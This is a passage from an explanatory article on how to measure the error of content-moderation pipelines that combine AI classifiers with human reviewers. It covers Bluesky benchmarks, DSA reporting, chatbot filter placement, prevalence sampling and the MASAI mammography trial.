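The model has its highest F1 on the moderated posts, although it flags about two thirds of the harmless ones. So many of these posts are unsafe that flagging every post would give almost the same F1, 0.91. All four models in the main comparison scored 0.92.

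The false-positive rate varies so much because the harmless posts differ between groups. Bluesky had already labeled those in the moderated group, so many probably look like violations, while most random posts do not. An operator who took the model's rates on near-moderated posts and corrected only for the base rate would expect about 17% precision and 87% recall on random posts, but the actual figures were 55% and 67%. Even after a base-rate correction, enriched samples can therefore understate a classifier's precision and overstate its recall.

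The model's recall on random posts is uncertain because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts. The model found about 18 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 81%.

The study compares the models with Bluesky's own moderation, a pipeline that includes people. Automated systems apply six of the nine labels, including those for pornography and self-harm, and human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats. Nobody reviewed the models' decisions, so the study compares classifiers alone with a working pipeline.

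Majumdar and colleagues report that the best model had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, nearly triple Bluesky's 0.22. Their figures for Bluesky are not quite consistent. They give its precision as 1.00 and its recall as 0.12, but also say that it labelled 0.6% of the 1,000 random posts. If all six of those posts were unsafe, Bluesky caught 6 of the 27 unsafe posts, which gives a recall of 0.22 and an F1 of 0.36. The model's F1 would still be higher, but less than double Bluesky's.

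Bluesky scored zero on near-moderated posts because the researchers chose only posts that it had not labelled. They judged about a third of these posts unsafe, which shows that Bluesky's pipeline lets harmful posts through. This result doesn't show how many the pipeline misses across the platform, because the researchers chose these posts for their similarity to violations.

### When reference labels disagree

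Bluesky and the two researchers may have interpreted Bluesky's policy differently for some of the posts it appears to have missed. The researchers agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). But Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers could not check that they were applying the same standard as the moderators.

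The choice of reference label can even determine whether a change improves a classifier. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, developed a method for adapting a safety classifier to an operator's own policy. It uses the classifier's internal state to estimate whether each decision conflicts with the policy, and reverses those that probably do. GPT-5-Nano, a small language model, applied the written policy to supply the labels for training and testing. The researchers then compared the same decisions with the human labels that came with the two datasets. The table gives the percentage of decisions that agreed with each reference, before and after the correction:

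| Classifier | Model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| **PKU-SafeRLHF** | | |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 86.4 → 92.6 | 89.2 → 92.2 |
| WildGuard | 90.6 → 93.2 | 91.7 → 92.3 |
| Beaver | 78.7 → 92.0 | 81.3 → 91.6 |
| **WildGuardMix** | | |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 92.3 → 94.3 | 95.0 → 94.6 |
| WildGuard | 93.2 → 94.5 | 98.7 → 95.7 |
| Beaver | 89.8 → 93.3 | 90.3 → 93.8 |

The correction helped in all six cases according to the model's labels, but made two of them worse according to the human labels. For WildGuard on WildGuardMix, it reduced the error rate from 6.8% to 5.5% when measured against the model's labels, but raised it from 1.3% to 4.3% when measured against the human labels.

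Sandoval and Topcu explain that the correction moves a classifier towards the language model's judgements, which agree with the human labels on 93.0% of WildGuardMix items. A classifier that started well above 93.0% on the human labels would therefore tend to score lower after the correction. WildGuard started at 98.7%, partly because it had trained on similar data.

The disagreement also limits how accurate any classifier can be by both standards. The two sets of labels differ on 7.0% of WildGuardMix items. A classifier that labels every item safe or unsafe must be wrong by one standard on each of those items. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 7.0%, so they cannot both be below 3.5%.

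A difference of a few points between two classifiers may depend on whose labels the researchers used. On WildGuardMix, the corrected Beaver and the original WildGuard score 93.3% and 93.2% against the language model's labels, but WildGuard leads by 4.9 points against the human labels. Both sets of labels could be right, because the people and the language model may have applied different policies. An operator needs labels that follow the policy its own reviewers use, or the benchmark will count some of the reviewers' correct decisions as errors.

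### A contest between models and moderators

Some studies score both people and classifiers but don't measure a pipeline that combines them. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI models with professional reviewers on brand safety, the practice of keeping advertisements away from content that advertisers want to avoid. It used 1,500 videos, and 823 of them (55%) belonged to a category some advertisers avoid, such as alcohol, military conflict or children's content. The best models had an F1 of 0.91 and the reviewers 0.98. Reviewing the videos cost $974 with people and $28 or $56 with the two best models.

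The reviewers' score may be too high. They labeled the dataset, and a senior colleague measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their labels. Someone who checks an existing label may be more likely to agree with it than someone who labels the video independently.

Even if the scores are right, they don't determine how well people and a model would work together. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.98, which means it missed about 16 of the 823 risky videos and wrongly flagged about 154 safe ones. The reviewers had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97, or about 25 misses and 16 wrongful flags. Suppose reviewers now check only the videos that Gemini flags, and judge each one exactly as they did in the study:

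| | Risky videos missed | Safe videos flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 16 | 154 | 170 |
| Reviewers alone | 25 | 16 | 41 |
| Both, at best | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Both, at worst | 41 | 16 | 57 |

A risky video gets through if either Gemini or the reviewer misses it. If Gemini's 16 misses are all among the reviewers' 25, the pipeline misses 25 videos, but if none are, it misses 41. A safe video stays flagged only if both wrongly flag it, which could happen anywhere from 0 to 16 times. The published scores are therefore consistent with anywhere from 25 to 57 errors in total, so the pipeline could do better or worse than reviewers working alone.

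In either case, people would review about 960 videos instead of 1,500. Levi and colleagues suggest this arrangement, with AI filtering the videos and people checking the results, but did not test it. The calculation also assumes that reviewers would make the same decisions if they knew Gemini had flagged a video. Evidence on how people respond to classifiers makes that assumption doubtful.

### What AI developers report

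AI developers also publish figures from review queues, usually covering one part of the pipeline. OpenAI's figure of 72% for its image classifier comes from production images and is calculated as if the reviewers' decisions were all correct. If the reviewers made mistakes at the same rates as in the 10,000-item example, clearing 10% of the abuse images and confirming 2% of the others, about 80% of the classifier's flags would have been right. The 72% would then understate the classifier's precision and would not show the reviewers' mistakes.

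OpenAI's recall figures for different racial groups come from a labelled evaluation set. They measure what the classifier detects, not what happens after a reviewer sees the image. The company's count of referrals to the police has no baseline, so it is not an error rate.

Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code measured people's decisions as well as the classifier's, but only on dangerous commands. It compared approval by the user with approval by the classifier, and did not test a queue in which people review what the classifier flags.

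### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, requires providers to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the usual definition, the share of correct predictions, is unsuitable when violations are rare. They also note that the Act does not specify which data a platform should use or what counts as the correct label.

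*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addresses some of these objections. It introduced standard templates for data from July 2025 onwards, with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must report these for each type of moderation system and describe how they calculated them. Information about the accuracy of their human reviewers is optional.

The instructions call for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes recall hard to interpret. They do not specify how to find the violations that stayed up. A platform that used only its removed posts would have the selective labels problem and report a recall of 100%.

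Two platforms can also both report 95% accuracy and mean different things by it. One might check a sample of its automatic removals and find that 95% were right. The other might test its classifier on a random sample of posts, 1% of them harmful, and find that it has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. This classifier is also right on 95% of posts, because it passes most of the harmless ones, but only 15% of its flags are right.

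Successful appeals do not show how many removals were wrong. TechArena (2026) reports that in the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide, 152.6 million of them through automation, and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. TikTok therefore reinstated 4.8% of the videos it removed, but that is the true share of wrongful removals only if TikTok reviewed and reversed every wrongful removal. The figure would be the same if 10% of removals were wrong and TikTok reversed slightly fewer than half of those.

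The reinstatement figure also leaves out violations that TikTok never removed. The removed videos made up about 0.5% of uploads, so users uploaded roughly 35 billion videos. If 0.1% of the remaining videos broke the rules, TikTok missed about 35 million, or four times as many as it reinstated. TikTok's 99.1% "proactive removal rate" is the share of removed videos that TikTok found before anyone reported them, so it also excludes the violations TikTok missed.

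Reversal rates can differ widely between groups of disputed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears complaints about social media decisions, overturned the platform's decision in more than three quarters of its rulings, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In some of those cases, it ruled for the user only because the platform had not sent it the content. Because people choose which cases to bring, neither this rate nor TikTok's 4.8% measures a platform's overall error rate.

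The total number of reversals is just as hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversed decisions as a sign that users can now enforce their rights. A platform with an easy appeals process may reverse more decisions than one that makes more mistakes but discourages complaints.

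Appeals can still help detect a change. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines whether a sudden rise in Meta's enforcement meant the company had begun to remove more harmless posts. If it had, users might appeal more often and win more of their appeals. Meta publishes both figures, so outsiders can check whether they rose.

One figure in the DSA templates covers more of the pipeline. Platforms must report users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views. That figure can include posts the classifier missed, posts reviewers wrongly cleared and posts seen while awaiting review. It excludes wrongful removals and does not show which part of the pipeline failed.

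Outsiders would need to connect several of these figures to work out where errors arise. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, found that DSA reports often give numbers for moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions without linking them. *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's DSA data, similarly argues for evaluating a platform's processes together.

### What standalone benchmarks are good for

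Standalone benchmarks remain useful because they are cheap and easy to repeat. Testing one version of the policy instructions on all 4,000 posts in ModerationBench cost $17 to $63 with the two commercial models, so Majumdar and colleagues could test several versions on the same posts. Adding detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. An operator repeating such a comparison with human reviewers would have to either recruit a new group each time or reuse people who had already seen the posts.

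Benchmarks also allow comparisons between classifiers from different developers. A pipeline result depends on a service's reviewers, policy and workload, so the developer of a public guard model can't produce a result that applies to every customer. A common test can still help narrow the choice. When Kivlichan and colleagues paired classifiers with a simulated moderator, the ones with the highest AUC on their own also had the highest AUC in the pairing.

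Benchmarks are perhaps most useful for finding faults before a classifier reaches users. Levi and colleagues found that GPT-4o detected only 64% of videos involving death, injury or military conflict, but 92% in each of the other two categories. All six models they tested wrongly classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug-related. Majumdar and colleagues found that a version of Llama trained specifically for safety had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was based on. *UniGuard* reports that one specialised guard model did well on a test of policy compliance but failed on a test of AI agents' behaviour.

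These tests can also reveal faults that matter for routing. Sandoval and Topcu tried to find the unsafe items that Llama-Guard-3 had missed on PKU-SafeRLHF. Their method caught 22% of them using only the classifier's confidence score and 70% using its internal state. They explain that the classifier confidently labeled many of the missed items "safe", so the score gives little sign of a mistake. A benchmark can show this before an operator builds a queue that sends people only the items with uncertain scores.

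## What an evaluation of the whole pipeline requires

A benchmark can find faults in a classifier, but pipeline error also depends on the reviewers, the queue and the items nobody reviews. To measure pipeline error, an operator has to follow a sample of incoming items to their final decisions and compare those decisions with independent labels.

### The design, step by step

The evaluation needs a unit, such as a post, a conversation or an account, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a user sends 40 messages about a planned attack, the classifier flags one of them, and staff ban the user after reading the rest. The classifier's recall is 2.5% when measured by message, even though the pipeline caught the only user planning an attack. The unit should match the decision that matters, which here is whether to ban the user.

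Before seeing any results, the operator should also set the penalties for a missed harmful item, a wrongful removal and a review. In the 10,000-item example, a small change in the penalty for a review reversed the choice between the two thresholds. An operator who sets the penalties afterwards could justify either threshold.

The evaluation has to cover all incoming items. Nobody can label them all, so the operator labels a random sample of real traffic, including items the classifier did not flag, and uses it to estimate the result for all items.

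The sampled items should go through the pipeline as usual, with the same reviewers, interface and pace, and mixed with the reviewers' other work, because fatigue, the rarity of the content they are looking for and the classifier's output can all affect their decisions. Other people should supply the reference labels, with more time for each item and without seeing the classifier's output or the reviewer's decision, which might influence them.

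The operator then compares at least four ways of making the decisions: the classifier alone, people alone, the present pipeline and the proposed one. In the 10,000-item example, with setting A as the present pipeline and setting B as the proposed one, the comparison looks like this:

| | Harmful items left up | Harmless items removed | Total errors | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (setting A) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 0 |
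| People alone | 10 | 198 | 208 | 10,000 |
| Present pipeline (setting A) | 46 | 0.8 | 46.8 | 100 |
| Proposed pipeline (setting B) | 19 | 8.2 | 27.2 | 500 |

People alone miss the fewest harmful items, but they make the most errors overall because they wrongly remove 2% of the 9,900 harmless items. Even with free reviews, people alone would do better than the proposed pipeline only if a miss were more than 21 times as bad as a wrongful removal.

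Leaving out one of the four can hide an important result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without that third score, the trial would have suggested that GPT-4 could contribute little to diagnosis, when the doctors were making poor use of it.

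Finally, the report should give the number of reviews and the waiting times along with the errors. It should include the share of items that wait longer than, say, an hour, because a queue that is empty at night and five hours long in the evening can still have a short average wait.

### Counting what users receive

Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, applied part of this design to chatbots. The researchers work at Microsoft and at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They compared filters on the user's prompt, on the model's response, and on both, and measured what the user finally received. Their unit is a turn, meaning one prompt and its outcome, and they use two main measures:

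- Usefulness is the share of all turns that end with a response that is shown, harmless and relevant.
- Harmful Exposure is the share of all turns that end with a harmful response shown to the user.

A refusal can count as relevant if it refers to the request, while a standard block message never counts as useful.

The first test used the researchers' own benchmark of 1,250 single-turn English conversations. Trained annotators wrote the prompts, which cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, and GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered them. People labelled every prompt and response. The filter was Microsoft's commercial moderation service. The second test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset. GPT-5 generated new responses, the filter was a public one, and language models served as graders.

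The table gives counts, with shares of all turns and 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Where the paper gives no interval, the one shown was calculated with the same formula.

| Filter on | Useful responses | Harmful responses shown | Turns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own benchmark (1,250 turns)** | | | |
| Nothing | 1,175 (94.0%; 92.5–95.2) | 46 (3.68%; 2.77–4.87) | 0 |
| Prompts | 598 (47.8%; 45.1–50.6) | 16 (1.28%; 0.79–2.07) | 622 |
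| Responses | 1,071 (85.7%; 83.6–87.5) | 30 (2.40%; 1.69–3.41) | 120 |
| Both | 573 (45.8%; 43.1–48.6) | 12 (0.96%; 0.55–1.67) | 651 |
| Responses, with rewriting | 1,188 (95.0%; 93.7–96.1) | 30 (2.40%; 1.69–3.41) | 3 |
| **ToxicChat (5,654 turns)** | | | |
| Nothing | 5,416 (95.8%; 95.2–96.3) | 75 (1.33%; 1.06–1.66) | 0 |
| Prompts | 4,767 (84.3%; 83.3–85.2) | 16 (0.28%; 0.17–0.46) | 726 |
| Responses | 5,233 (92.6%; 91.8–93.2) | 35 (0.62%; 0.45–0.86) | 230 |
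| Both | 4,704 (83.2%; 82.2–84.2) | 11 (0.19%; 0.11–0.35) | 794 |
| Responses, with rewriting | 5,427 (96.0%; 95.4–96.5) | 35 (0.62%; 0.45–0.86) | 28 |

In both tests, filtering only responses kept more useful answers than the other two placements, and filtering both prompts and responses let the fewest harmful answers through. About half of the ToxicChat prompts came from the data used to train the public filter, but the placements ranked in the same order on the other half.

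The standalone figures for the first benchmark would have led to the opposite conclusion. Of the 622 prompts that the filter blocked, 581 were harmful, a precision of 93%. Of the 120 responses it blocked, only 16 were harmful, a precision of 13%, and it missed 30 of the 46 harmful responses. But the chatbot already responded safely to most harmful prompts. Only 30 of the 622 blocked prompts would have led to a harmful response, so most of the prompt blocks that counted as correct did not prevent one.

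How much this gap matters depends on the value of a good refusal. Many of the useful responses lost to the prompt filter were refusals of harmful requests, and some operators would not mind showing a block message instead. If only blocked harmless prompts count as a loss, the gap almost disappears. The prompt filter then has 57 errors (41 harmless prompts blocked and 16 harmful responses let through), and the response filter has 56 (26 blocked and 30 let through). If each harmful response counts double, the prompt filter does better, with a weighted total of 73 errors compared with 86.

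Hu and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling for Harmful Exposure and choosing the most useful arrangement below it. A ceiling of 2%, for example, would rule out filtering only responses, and filtering only prompts would be more useful than filtering both. But the interval for exposure with only a response filter runs from 1.7% to 3.4%, so the true value could be below the ceiling.

They prefer Harmful Exposure to the share of shown responses that are harmful, because an operator can lower that share by blocking more. On the first benchmark, adding a prompt filter to the response filter lowered the share from 30 in 1,130 (2.65%) to 12 in 599 (2.00%). The 531 extra blocked turns contained 18 harmful responses (3.4%) and 498 useful ones. The share fell because 3.4% is slightly above the previous 2.65%, so even a filter that selects little better than at random can lower it.

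The same objection applies to Harmful Exposure, which falls to zero if the operator blocks everything. Evaluators therefore have to read it together with Usefulness, which shows what users lose when the operator blocks responses. The advantage of Harmful Exposure is that its denominator never changes. When rewriting replaced blocking, users saw the same 30 harmful responses, and Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40%. The share of shown responses that were harmful fell from 2.65% to 2.41%, but only because the system showed 117 more harmless ones.

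In the rewriting arrangement, a small language model replaces each flagged response with a safer answer or a refusal that fits the request. The filter checks the new text once and blocks it if it still fails. On the first benchmark, people judged all 117 rewritten responses that passed to be safe and relevant. Rewriting could not help with the 30 harmful responses that the filter did not flag.

The researchers read 109 rewritten responses and found a kind of damage that even Usefulness did not capture. In some cases related to self-harm, the rewrite left out a crisis hotline that the original had included.

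### Adding reviewers to such a test

People labelled the data in this study, but nobody reviewed flagged responses while the system was running. Chatbot users will not wait an hour for an answer, so a reviewer could rarely release a wrongly blocked response in time for it to be useful. Reviewers more often decide afterwards whether to warn or ban the user. An evaluation that included those decisions would need to assess conversations or accounts rather than single turns, and to count justified bans, wrongful bans, missed cases and the time before each decision.

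The study's annotators could not also act as the reviewers, because every review would then be correct by definition.

The queue would also have to resemble a real one. In the first benchmark, the response filter flagged 9.6% of turns. When Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs, the same arrangement blocked about 0.11%. At that rate, it would take about 105,000 ordinary turns to produce the 120 flags that came from the 1,250 turns written for the benchmark. Reviewers working through the benchmark would see far more harmful requests per hour than in their normal work, and their decisions might not carry over to that work.

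### Estimating what nobody flagged

Flagged items are few enough to label, and the difficulty lies with the rest. Suppose a classifier leaves ten million items unflagged, and people check a random 3,000 of them without finding a single harmful one. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^3,000

If 0.1% of the items were harmful, people checking a random sample of 3,000 would find none about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore just about compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 harmful items in ten million. To lower this limit to 1,000 harmful items, people would have to check 30,000 items and again find none.

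Stratified sampling uses the labels more efficiently. The operator divides the unflagged items into groups, samples some groups more heavily, and weights each group's results by its real size. Say 100,000 of the ten million items scored just below the threshold, and 5% of those are harmful. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of these items, of which one or two would be harmful. If people instead check 1,500 items from this group, they should find about 75 harmful ones, which gives an estimate of between about 4,000 and 6,200 harmful items in the whole group.

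The other 1,500 labels go to the 9.9 million items with lower scores. If people find nothing harmful there, the limit for that group is 0.2%, or almost 20,000 items, twice the limit from the simple sample of all items. Stratification thus gives a better estimate of the near misses and a worse one of harmful items that the classifier scored low, such as coded abuse. An operator who worries about those low-scoring items should use most of the labels on them.

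Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this every day. Prevalence here is the share of all views that went to content that breaks a policy. Instead of a few groups, Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection, which in the basic version is proportional to

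views × (risk score + a small constant)

The constant ensures that an item with a very low score can still be selected, and items without a score get a typical one. This satisfies one of the conditions for measuring performance with selective labels, that every kind of item has some chance of review. The estimate then undoes the uneven selection by dividing each item's views by its chance of selection, p:

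prevalence = Σ(views × violation / p) / Σ(views / p)

Here "violation" is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if not. If two items have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first is about nine times as likely to enter the sample and, if sampled, counts about a ninth as much. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, so Pinterest can compare results from before and after a change to its classifier.

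In three policy areas, this selection made the share of violating items in the sample 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as high as selection by views alone. If 0.1% of views went to violating content, an 11.4-fold increase would mean about 110 violations among 10,000 labeled items instead of 10. Pinterest does not disclose the actual prevalence. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each area, it can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the average from one week to the next.

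A language model supplies most of the labels. Policy experts label a test set that the model must pass first, and people then check a random part of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' and its F1 within about 0.5%. For rare harms, though, even a low false-positive rate can swamp the result. The paper gives a standard correction:

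true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

where r is the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate. If the model labels 0.5% of views as violating, with r = 90% and f = 0.3%, the true prevalence is about 0.22%. If f is actually 0.4%, it is about 0.11%. Pinning f down to within 0.1 percentage points would take human labels for roughly 11,500 harmless items.

Pinterest usually leaves this correction out of its main figure and monitors the model's error rates separately. Changes in the figure over time are therefore more reliable than the figure itself, as long as the model's errors stay about the same. It is a worse problem if the labelling model and the classifier both miss the same coded abuse, because the measured prevalence will then exclude it too. The human checks guard against this.

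Prevalence, like the exposure figures the Digital Services Act requires, leaves out wrongful removals. To measure those, the operator needs a second random sample, drawn from the removed items, which people label again without knowing the original decision. A threat that only its target sees also adds almost nothing to prevalence, so measuring such harms requires a sample of items or reports instead of views.

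### A randomised trial with people in the pipeline

The best example of a full evaluation is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial compared this with a pipeline in which an AI system decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram and then helped them read it.

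In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software randomly assigned each examination to one of the two pipelines after the images had been taken. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for more tests.

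The researchers hoped the scores would make radiologists more likely to recall women with high scores and less likely to recall those with low ones. In an early analysis, the 7% of examinations with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last one. These include the ones that the pipeline missed. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers found at screening and the workload, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the interval cancers:

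| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

(The numbers of interval cancers follow from the published rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women.)

The AI pipeline found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and about the same number of false alarms. The trial was designed to test whether the pipeline would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the pipeline stayed within the 20% limit, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers.

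Sensitivity (recall) rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening found 76 more cancers, while there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have appeared years later or never caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial's three published analyses did not examine overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have needed treatment, or deaths from breast cancer.

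Several features of the trial would also work in content moderation. The researchers set the main outcome and the acceptable loss in advance, and they counted every woman screened. They planned an early safety check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had dropped to 3 per 1,000. They also measured the number of readings as a separate outcome. An operator could similarly decide in advance how many more missed items it would accept in return for halving the number of reviews.

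Other features do not apply to content moderation. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, which is impossible for a platform with millions of posts per reviewer. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered eventually and recorded in a national register. There is usually no such record of missed harmful posts, so moderation needs the random samples described above in place of interval cancers.

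The trial also tested the routing and the on-screen help together, so it can't separate their effects. All 16 radiologists, most of them experienced, worked at one centre with one AI system and one make of mammography machine.

Randomisation is harder in moderation too, because items affect each other. In the earlier queueing example, classifier A caused less harm than classifier B (960 hours of visible harmful posts, against 1,075) because only B's flags exceeded review capacity. Suppose a trial gives half of the posts to each classifier but sends all flags to the same reviewers. Together the classifiers produce 107.5 flags an hour, but the reviewers can check only 100, so a queue builds up and delays both groups equally. Scaled to the full number of posts, the totals become about 1,128 hours for A and 743 for B, so the trial would make B look better even though A causes less harm when used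 alone. Giving each group its own half of the reviewers would avoid this.

Users can also see posts from both groups and react to what happened to other people's posts. Assigning whole communities to one pipeline or the other would reduce this overlap, but it would take more data for a precise result.

### From simulation to randomised rollout

A trial of this kind is the last and most expensive of several possible tests:

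| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with modelled reviewers or queues | How results depend on the assumptions, and which designs fail even under good conditions | Whether real people and traffic fit the assumptions |
| Replay of past cases through a new classifier | The classifier's decisions and the likely number of reviews | How reviewers would respond, and the labels of items nobody reviewed |
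| Shadow running on live items, with no effect on decisions | Current volume, speed, and disagreements with the present classifier | Reviewers' responses, real delays and users' reactions |
| Randomised rollout | The effect of the whole change on the chosen outcomes | Which part caused the effect, and whether it will last |

Simulations are useful for ruling out routing rules. If a rule does badly even with a simulated moderator who never makes mistakes, like the one in the study by Kivlichan and colleagues, there is little reason to try it with real moderators. Good results in a simulation are weaker evidence, because the moderator's accuracy was assumed, not measured.

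A replay uses real cases. Ridley's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes one, done before MASAI, that used past mammograms from more than 7,000 women. The replay suggested that AI could cut radiologists' work by more than half and catch more of the cancers that appeared later. It could not show how radiologists would read the images after seeing the AI's scores.

The replay by Hu and colleagues has a different weakness. Its counts rest on automatic labels that nobody checked, because privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations. On the 150,454 real inputs, removing the prompt filter and keeping the response filter reduced blocked turns from about 224 to 172 and increased harmful responses shown from about 118 to 120. To check such labels, an operator under similar privacy rules would need users' consent or a privacy-protecting way to review a small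 sample.

Shadow running shows whether a replay's results still hold for today's traffic. It also reduces the labelling needed to compare two classifiers, since they can differ in error only on items where their decisions differ. In the 10,000-item example, labelling the 400 items that only the lower threshold flags is enough to give the exact difference in standalone error. Those labels would not identify the harmful items that both settings miss.

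Some studies come close to shadow running but let the new system act on a few cases. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Because the first readings were independent, researchers could compare the radiologists and the AI on the same women. The design could not measure how a first reading changes when the radiologist sees the AI's result, as radiologists did in the MASAI pipeline.

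An operator can also introduce a new pipeline everywhere and compare results before and after. This is simpler than a randomised rollout, but other changes over the same period can affect the comparison. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, cites two non-randomised studies of AI-supported mammography in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. Detection also rose in MASAI, by 29%. One of the non-randomised studies also found 32% fewer false positives, whereas MASAI found no reduction. The studies used AI in different ways, so their designs may not explain the difference, but without randomisation it is hard to know. The risk that other changes will distort the comparison is greater in moderation, where a single news event can change what people post overnight.

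### When the classifier changes before the results arrive

Trials are slow, and developers update classifiers often. A moderation team that updates its classifier every month can't wait years for a result. MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of the AI system, and version 2.1 now exists. England's health service began a larger trial in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

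Moderation trials can be faster than medical trials, where much of the delay comes from recruiting patients and waiting for cancers to appear. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between 46.8 and 27.2 errors per 10,000 items, an operator would need about 15,000 items in each group. A large platform receives that many in seconds, so the limiting step is obtaining reference labels for all 30,000. Assigning whole communities to each group, rather than individual items, would require more labels.

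A short trial misses slow changes in the reviewers. For example, the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected the AI's flags less often by the second year, and a two-week trial would not have shown this change.

In practice, an operator can test the components often and the whole pipeline less often. At each update, the operator can run the new classifier on a labelled test set, run it alongside the old one without acting on its output, and check that reviewers can handle the expected number of flags. The operator might evaluate the whole pipeline, including the reviewers, every few months and after a change in policy, in what reviewers see, or in the kind of items that reach them.

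This only works if the component results predict the pipeline results. The operator can test this by calculating the expected pipeline error before each full evaluation, using the classifier's latest results and the reviewers' known error rates. For setting B, the expected error would be 27.2 per 10,000 items. If the measured error is 45, something that the component tests don't measure has changed, such as the reviewers' attention or the length of the queue. A few correct predictions are weak evidence, because random guesses about whether the pipeline will get better or worse would be right five times in a row one time in 32.

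The choice of component measure also matters, because an update can clearly improve one measure and barely change another. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of the mammography system on past Norwegian cases. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

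Lång and colleagues planned for such updates by storing the trial's mammograms, so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. A moderation team could likewise keep the labelled random sample from each full evaluation, adding new items as language and tactics change. Neither archive shows how reviewers would respond to the new scores. Someone would have to test version 2.1 with radiologists to find out whether it reduces interval cancers in practice, and so which of the two measures is the better guide.
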